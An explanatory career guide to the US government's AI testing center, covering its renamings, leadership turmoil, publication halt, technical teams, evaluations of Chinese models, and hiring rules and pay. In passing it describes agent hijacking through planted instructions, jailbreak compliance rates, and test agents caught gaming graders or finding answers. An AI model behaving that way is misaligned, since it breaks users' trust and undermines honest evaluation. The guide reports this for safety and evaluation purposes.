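# Working at the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI, now CAISSI) as a career route

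## What the center is and how it has changed since 2023

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US government's main unit for testing advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI model's abilities and behavior, and write voluntary guidance for companies. This makes it an obvious option for researchers and engineers who want to work on AI safety inside the US government. The center began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name around the end of September 2026. Two directors left in the first seven months of 2026.

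The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. NIST calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and helps industry write technical standards. It has no general power to regulate AI.

The center therefore depends on companies' consent and cannot order them to hand over a model. Its mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, refers to voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations. The risks listed there are the ones officials think they can demonstrate: cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

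### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). In February 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* still described an institute that "will be established" at NIST. Raimondo made Elizabeth Kelly its first director and Elham Tabassi, a career measurement scientist, its chief technology officer. Kelly was then a special assistant to the president for economic policy, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI advisor (NIST, 2024).

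Kelly's main achievement was securing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute's staff test their models before release, known as pre-deployment testing (Insurance Journal, 2025). Under her the institute also began working with similar bodies abroad. NIST's list of the center's releases from this period includes a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart and the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, held in San Francisco. Kelly left in early February 2025, about a year after taking the job and just over two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

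Trump had by then rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that this did not abolish the institute. But after Axios and Bloomberg reported on 19 February on layoffs aimed at NIST, Meyer concluded that the institute was "effectively done for anyway". The cuts fell on recent hires. Federal agencies can dismiss new employees with much less process during a probationary period, which usually lasts a year or two. The institute was barely a year old, so few of its staff had completed theirs. It is not known how many of them lost their jobs. The reporting concerned NIST more broadly, and a NIST-wide figure would not show the center's own losses.

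The administration kept the institute but renamed it. In May 2025 it was planning to use the name Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same duties as before, including international work, which had been in doubt because the government left the institute out of its delegation to an AI summit in Paris that winter. Within a week the administration had dropped "safety" from the name, and on Tuesday 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The date of the announcement is inferred from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation posted the next day.

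Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd, since companies were free to ignore the office's guidance. The organization also changed less than his rhetoric suggested. NIST (2025) told its own advisers and staff that the center would stay within NIST and serve as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. The center's mission did shift toward national security and competition with China. Reflecting that shift, it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026.

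### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run the center. Burns was out within days, and there are two accounts of why.

On 23 April, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Commerce had chosen Burns and then selected someone else while he was still being onboarded. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. But according to a summary of the Washington Post's account by MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed the removal to Burns's ties to the company and put his tenure at four days.

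The accounts differ on whether Burns had started, and the evidence leans toward the Post's version. An Associated Press story, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), later said the government had hired the director and then fired him within days. Mitchell's own article carries a note that an earlier version had said Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests he had already joined. However, The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) was still giving the onboarding version in July. The two accounts don't conflict on motive, because Commerce gave no reason for changing its mind. The Post's explanation is consistent with events at the time, when Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, but that doesn't prove it.

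The replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department's April statement had called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary. The department may have planned a short appointment without advertising it, but the claim surfaced only once Fall was leaving. He has since become a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which announced the appointment in October (CSIS, 2026).

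Raman became the center's acting director while remaining director of NIST. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and had been sworn in as NIST director only on 30 June. Commerce expected to name a permanent head of the center "in the coming weeks". In late November NIST's page for the center still listed no director, and no appointment was publicly known by early December.

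### The halt to publication

Between those two departures, the center lost much of its freedom to publish. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) up to 30 days before wider release. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo covered the report in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

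The stated reason was that the center should pause while the government put the order into effect. The underlying concern was that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. This concern has some merit, since a detailed public account of a model's offensive hacking abilities may help attackers. Still, it does not obviously justify withholding every finding about a model, and no report gave an end date for the pause.

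The order also told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It let the NSA director decide when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials told the Journal that this gave a new group a job the center was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nine days later Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between the two. The Journal's sources expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

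The first public objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the center keep working alongside the other agencies and that they let it publish "to the extent possible". He did not ask the government to undo the order. He argued that open findings help outside researchers and the companies that build on them, and that the center's public comparisons had steered American businesses away from insecure Chinese models. His office released the letter four days later under a blunter headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

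The center still published some assessments after the reported instruction. About five weeks later, it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The report judged the model similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. Six days later, the center released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the UK AI Security Institute about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average.

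That second report says the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps and achieved the most severe kind of exploit on an average of 20 of 41 test vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. It does not attach those averages to named American models. The center later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which appeared in August. It also kept issuing guidance. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the center helped write, set out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions nobody told them to take. In November the center opened a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much more people can do with a model's help than without it.

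So the Associated Press overstated the restriction in November when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. The restriction probably applies to reports about particular American models that companies share under agreement. But all the models named in NIST's list of the center's releases since the first renaming are Chinese, even in releases from before June 2026, so the halt may have blocked upcoming reports more than it ended an established series.

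In August, the Associated Press reported, lawmakers began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the center a permanent unit of NIST, which would at least prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing it in a future reorganization.

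### "Super Intelligence" and the pull of the White House

The center's second renaming came from a government-wide change in terminology. In September 2026 Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, that told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. The new term keeps the old term's statutory definition for now, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In US government documents, "SI" therefore covers ordinary AI systems as well as the hypothetical machines, far beyond human ability, that researchers usually mean by "superintelligence". NIST complied quickly. Its general page on AI, online since 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and the current version dates from 30 September. CAISI became CAISSI at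 about the same time.

More consequential changes came in October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report to him and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Its four leaders come from the intelligence community, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the center.

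On 12 October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the report, in which a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leadership needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official gave a more amicable account, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. If that is right, shared control goes back to about April, the month of the Burns episode, and one of the two co-managers was among those who later told the center to stop publishing.

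By 8 November the arrangement sounded looser. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Neither this account nor The Information's establishes that anyone has formally changed jobs, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Officially, the center remains part of NIST, and its October guidance appeared under NIST's name.

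People who follow the center disagree about whether this is bad for it. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might soften or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. The immediate difficulty for technical staff is that the acting director also has to run all of NIST, and some of the center's senior people may be answering to two officials in another building.

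## The technical work and how staff are hired

The center splits its technical work among six small teams: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. As of mid-November 2026, CAISSI listed all six as not hiring on its careers page, which it had last updated on 30 September. The job notices from earlier in the year are still the best guide to what the center will look for when it recruits again.

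### What each team produces

The Frontier Assessment team has the broadest job. Its members estimate how capable American and foreign models are and work with AI companies on pre-deployment testing. They write the software that runs the tests, work out methods for tricky problems such as giving partial credit on long tasks, and turn the results into memos and briefings for officials. NIST also wanted the team's new hires to track how widely people are adopting AI.

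The Cyber team tests whether models can find software vulnerabilities, write exploits for them and automate the stages of an attack. One of the center's tests uses 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Some of the team's work isn't coding. For a senior post, NIST wanted someone to compare the tests with real attackers' methods and explain the results to national security officials.

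Chem/Bio covers both general chatbots and specialist models that predict or design proteins and other molecules. NIST sought a researcher to adapt the specialist models for testing, assemble datasets with known answers, calculate the uncertainty in the results and judge what the results mean for biosecurity. A separate lead biologist post involved developing questions and scoring guides for evaluations of large language models, according to a repost of the NIST notice.

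Agent Security studies AI agents, which use tools and take actions for a user. A central concern is agent hijacking. NIST explains that an attacker plants instructions in an email, website or code repository, and an agent that reads them may carry them out, for instance by sending the attacker the user's private data. The center's test for this, HijackEval, puts agents in a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendars and documents. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff try attacks they find online and run an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. The team also writes security guidance, and NIST expected new hires to advise other agencies on using AI safely.

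Applied Systems is the most academic of the teams, and its members publish peer-reviewed papers. It studies what happens when people use AI in real workplaces, using field tests and studies of uplift, the gain people get from a model's help. It also checks whether benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) measure what they are supposed to. In November, NIST released draft guidance on uplift studies, one of this team's subjects, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

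Partnerships manages the agreements with AI companies and universities, drafts guidelines, and works with the rest of NIST on voluntary standards. Its staff are more likely to produce a contract or a guidance document than an experiment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented one such guidance document, a draft open for comment until the end of March 2026.

A fair amount of the work is checking whether the center's own results can be trusted. CAISI staff built a tool that uses a language model to search the records of past agent tests for cheating. It found cases of "solution contamination", where an agent finds the answer instead of working it out, and "grader gaming", where an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without properly doing the task. People then checked each case of successful cheating that the center reported.

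### An example: testing DeepSeek

The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek drew on several of these specialties. Staff compared three of the Chinese company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, including both public ones and private ones that the center had built with universities and other agencies.

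The main results, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, fall into four groups:

- **Capability.** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, across 13 benchmarks.
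- **Security.** Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

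Lutnick's summary of this, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", is stronger than the evidence. The cost finding uses only one American model for comparison, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. The researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The jailbreaking result also needs careful interpretation because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaking prompts, according to the center's later report on GLM-5.2.

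The cost finding didn't last, either. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI listed this among its key findings under the same commerce secretary, which is some evidence that staff could still publish an unflattering result about American products.

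The V4 report also shows how the center arrives at a single capability score. It borrows a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Staff find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, in this case from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and put the abilities on a scale like chess ratings. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance, that gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

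By this measure DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, performing much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only about two months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But the eight-month figure depends on which tests the center included and on how it weighted them, which was equally across five quite different subjects.

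By July the security results had also changed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, though it resisted attacks from the center's automated system less well than closed American models did. So the 2025 results describe particular DeepSeek models and are a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

The GLM-5.2 report also shows some of the access staff have. For the capability tests, they ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. They published the scores a month after the reported halt to publication. On a test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the possible steps and GLM-5.2 achieved 21%.

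### A chemistry test built with Scale

Some of the center's work reaches the public through partners. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing infrastructure for AI, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the center had announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

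DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67%.

The more worrying result was that models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, though the researchers had expected them to. Models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, called this the most surprising finding.

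Scale describes DualChem as a way to study how much a model could help a novice. A model's accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, because a novice may not know what to ask or be able to apply a correct answer in a laboratory. An uplift study would measure the help directly. Scale hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in the benchmark's success.

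### What applicants need

NIST issued its 2026 job notices under direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency fill shortage occupations without the usual rating and ranking of applicants. NIST refers every applicant who meets the minimum qualifications to the hiring official, and veterans get no preference. This simplifies hiring but doesn't make the jobs easy to get.

Most of the posts were open at two of NIST's pay grades, ZP-IV and ZP-V. For ZP-IV, an applicant needs a year of relevant experience at the level of GS-12 on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. For ZP-V, the year must be at the level of GS-14. Work outside government counts, including unpaid work. What counts as relevant varies a good deal by team:

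| Team and post | Experience for ZP-IV | Experience for ZP-V |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security, research engineer or scientist | Building AI systems, adversarial machine learning or deep learning research, or cybersecurity (any one) | The same fields at an advanced level |
| Applied Systems, research scientist | Peer-reviewed publications, evaluating AI systems, and carrying research through from start to finish | The same, plus having designed and led AI evaluation research |
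| Chem/Bio, biological models | Research on biological AI models and an understanding of their security implications | Recognized leadership, such as having created a widely used benchmark or model |
| Cyber, senior post | Exploit development, vulnerability analysis or reverse engineering, with written or oral reporting | Expert-level work, plus turning technical findings into strategic assessments |
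| Frontier Assessment, technical staff | AI research or building software systems, as part of a team | Designing research methods or systems, and leading teams |
| Partnerships, manager | Not offered | Negotiating formal partnerships and running major policy programs |

Four of the six posts had no degree requirement, but applicants for them couldn't substitute education for experience. The Applied Systems post still favored people with a research background, because NIST required a record of peer-reviewed papers. The senior cyber post required a degree in computer science, or one with substantial mathematics and computing. The Partnerships post called for a social science degree, though relevant experience could replace it.

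The senior cyber post is also the only one of the six that lists a security clearance among its qualifications. Applicants must already hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which covers top secret material and especially sensitive intelligence, so someone who has never worked with classified information can't apply. The lead biologist post appears to need an SCI clearance too, though the evidence is a repost of the NIST notice on a commercial jobs site. A newcomer without a clearance would do better to look at the other teams.

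All employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or downtown San Francisco. Reviewers ignore anything after the second page of a resume, which should give the months and hours worked in each job. The application also has four optional essay questions, which nobody scores. Applicants must certify that they wrote the answers themselves, without a consultant or an AI model.

New staff take a drug test. They also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year. Ethics officials use the disclosure to look for conflicts of interest, so anyone with shares or options in an AI company should ask about those holdings before accepting an offer.

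### Pay and length of the job

The most recent pay range on an official page is from December 2025, when the center advertised for an AI research scientist in Applied Systems at ZP-IV or ZP-V. CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs* put the salary at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. Reposts of the CAISI notice for Frontier Assessment in February 2026 give $121,785 to $197,200. No official page confirms the February figures, but they are probably right, because both are about 1% higher than December's, which would fit a small annual raise for the same pay grades.

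These jobs are term appointments, which means they have an end date. NIST can extend them up to four years without holding another competition. After that, anyone who wanted to stay would presumably have to compete for a new position. The lead biologist post may have been an exception, since its reposted notice mentions a probationary period and lacks the four-year clause in the other notices.

First-year terms are harsher. NIST may require a one-year trial period, after which the employee loses the job unless the government certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Officials may consider the person's performance and conduct, but also the agency's needs, its goals and the efficiency of the federal service. Someone who does the work well could therefore still lose the job because priorities had shifted or nobody had signed the certification. The center's leadership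 has changed repeatedly in 2026, which makes this risk hard to dismiss.

### Other ways in

The best-supported alternative is the NRC Research Associateship Program, through which the National Academies place researchers in federal laboratories. According to the center's careers page, Applied Systems takes part, with application cycles in February and August. The center kept this information on the page when it marked the team as not hiring. The next cycle would be February 2027. A candidate should first ask whether the team has a suitable project and an adviser for it.

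Guest researcher arrangements are less certain. In December 2025, CAISI invited AI experts to register their interest and mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits alongside federal jobs. It described these as plans for "the coming months", and there is no confirmation that it is still taking people this way. According to the current careers page, some forms of engagement may allow alternatives to in-person work, which suggests the center hasn't ruled out outside collaborators. The interest form takes little effort to fill in, but it is not a job application.

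NIST also brings in researchers through its Professional Research Experience Program (PREP), in which a university or similar institution employs someone to work on a NIST project. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* post is for an applied AI scientist working on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. SURA's *NIST PREP Research Associate in Computer Science and AI* is a part-time post for someone with a bachelor's degree, at $20 to $24 an hour. Even full-time, the top rate would come to only about $50,000 a year. Nothing links either post to the center, and it isn't clear that either is still open. They may suit someone who wants experience at NIST, but it would help an applicant to find out which group they would join.

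The same caution applies to ordinary jobs elsewhere in the agency. NIST has advertised for a lead AI researcher in its Software and Systems Division in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to develop methods for evaluating AI. The work overlaps with the center's, but the job is in a different part of NIST and its closing date is unknown. Policy fellowships, which place scientists and engineers in government for a fixed period through an outside program, could in principle lead to the center too. But no fellowship is confirmed to place people there now, so applicants should ask a program whether it does before counting on it.

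## The case for joining and the case against

Geoffrey Irving led safety research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking a first government job, at the UK AI Security Institute. People considering a similar move often asked why, and Irving answered in *Why I joined AISI* that technical safety research is still critically important and can probably produce good solutions, but coordination also matters and is short of resources.

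The argument also applies to the American center, and is in one respect stronger there, because most of the leading developers are American. The center's staff are among the few federal employees who can test a frontier model and explain what the results mean. Budd, the Republican senator who wants the center to publish again, called them a trusted resource for the country's top AI companies. *Reflections on AISI*, an essay from inside the British institute, is also fairly optimistic about bureaucracy, arguing that a government team that gets results tends to win more freedom to work in its own way.

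In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) criticized the center's first renaming as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that gutted agencies, contradictory aims and susceptibility to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. Neither piece is career advice, but a candidate could reasonably conclude from them that a safety researcher at the center would be working on other people's priorities, for officials who could ignore the findings, and might make the arrangement look more credible than it is.

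### Is it still safety work?

NIST says the institute's May 2024 strategic vision rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. Neither principle appears in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released a year later. Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" and to look for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' AI systems. He also told it to track the adoption of foreign AI and help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Guarding against foreign regulation is very different from the institute's early work of building an international safety network.

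The testing itself changed less. In April 2024, Raimondo made Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on aligning AI with human intentions, the institute's head of AI safety. In *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the Commerce Department described his job as designing and running tests of frontier models for abilities that raised national security concerns. Much of the center's work today fits that description, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks continued after the change of government.

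Work on the social effects of AI fared worse. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. According to EMEA Tribune's repost, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, along with work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from. It asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" instead.

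The report is credible, but its scope is narrow. The agreement covered members of a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations, and the reported changes concerned what NIST wanted from them. The changes did not ban safety research or set the work of the institute's own employees. It is also doubtful that the consortium mattered much. FedScoop noted in May 2026, when the consortium dropped "safety" from its name, that the group's activities had been unclear since its founding in 2024, though it had grown from about 200 members to about 280.

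The best guide to what the administration wants from the center is The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. It contains seventeen recommendations that name the center, two of them word for word the same. CAISSI still describes these taskings on its careers page as being as important as ever. They sort roughly as follows:

| Kind of work | Recommendations | What they involve |
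|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 5 | National security risks in frontier models, flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and upkeep of security tests (listed twice) |
| Security and incident response | 6 | Protecting AI companies from theft and attack, standards for high-security data centers, sharing threat information, an assurance standard for intelligence agencies, and planning for AI failures |
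| Helping others test AI | 3 | Guidelines for federal agencies, meetings at least twice a year, and a hackathon for academics |
| Understanding and controlling models | 1 | A research program on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Intelligence | 1 | Collecting and sharing information on foreign frontier AI projects |
| Recruitment | 1 | Hiring leading AI researchers into government |

The White House put the center in charge of only three of these, all in the first row: testing frontier models for national security risks, assessing adversaries' AI, and checking Chinese models for propaganda. For most of the others, it is one of several agencies involved.

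The research program is the part of the plan closest to what many safety researchers worry about most, humans losing control of AI systems. Interpretability means working out how a model works internally, and control means keeping a model's behavior within bounds even if it can't be trusted. ARI put this research at the heart of the plan, which seems to overstate its role. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, leads the program, and the center is a collaborator. The plan's stated reason for the research is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake, not that models might escape human control.

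None of the center's six teams lists interpretability or control research among its activities. Agent Security does list reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Reward hacking is a small-scale version of the problem behind worries about loss of control. The center's search for cheating in its own test records deals with it directly, as does the October guidance on AI agents that take significant actions nobody asked for. As more such incidents occur, loss of control starts to qualify as a "demonstrable" risk, and the center may be able to do more on it without a change to its mandate.

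For now, though, most of the center's published tests measure what a model can do when someone asks. Those results matter for loss of control too, since a model would need strong hacking skills to break out of a company's network, but they give little evidence on whether it would try. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Someone who shares that view could do useful work at the center but would spend most of their time on misuse and on competition with China. For people mainly worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons, the mission has largely stayed the same.

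### Does anyone act on the results?

The center's access to unreleased American models comes from agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow the center to evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

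The companies had their own reasons to sign. The White House was then considering a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports, citing sources at top AI companies, that the labs felt they needed to work with the government to avoid more draconian steps. They also wanted to get cyber tools to defenders quickly. The center benefits from that pressure but doesn't control it.

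Trump's June 2026 executive order then created a second route for testing. As set out in The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the voluntary framework is meant to work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using a classified test of cyber abilities.
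2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose which partners get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licensing or approval system.

The order does not name the center or assign it a role. It only requires Treasury, the NSA and CISA to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, along with other officials. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May left Commerce out of that consultation and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Under the final order, the NSA director doesn't have to consult anyone from Commerce when deciding which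 models are covered.

The center may still have more influence than this suggests. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and Semafor reported that they expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. The center was doing many of those evaluations, so its methods may have shaped the new process. This is hard to check because the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

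The limits on the center's power are clearer. It can't demand a model or block a release. The Brennan Center pointed out that under the June order, developers can apparently release a model even if the government still has concerns after 30 days, though they would risk legal and financial retaliation.

That risk became concrete on 12 June, when another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic ended up taking both models down. This was a far stronger intervention than anything in the executive order. Lutnick told the center in his 2025 statement to coordinate with the bureau, so a test result could in principle influence an export control decision.

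In this case, something outside CAISSI seems to have prompted the order. The Brennan Center attributed it to another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards, and Axios reported that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISSI's director, meanwhile, was holding technical meetings in Washington. No public evidence shows that CAISSI's tests prompted the decision or that its staff had a chance to advise against it.

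The case for joining still holds despite this, because the government is short of expertise. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks across the government. The center is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News, which would cover about 50 salaries at the top of its advertised pay range with nothing left for computing. One more good researcher would noticeably increase what such an office can test. Whether that affects decisions depends on whether the officials making them consult the center, which the June order doesn't require.

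This is why the White House's reported move to bring the center's senior staff closer could help a researcher who mostly wants to affect what the government does. The senior staff would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, both of whom the NSA director must consult before deciding that a model is covered. An evaluator working for either of them would have a shorter route to that decision than one whose findings go up through Commerce.

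It would also leave the center's findings less protected. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out AI policy. That is harder in an office that answers informally to political appointees, one of whom was involved in telling it to stop publishing. The Brennan Center noted that David Sacks, who had already stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, reportedly still got the June order delayed and dropped his opposition only after the review period was cut to 30 days. If a former adviser could do that to a presidential order, a test report would be easier to suppress.

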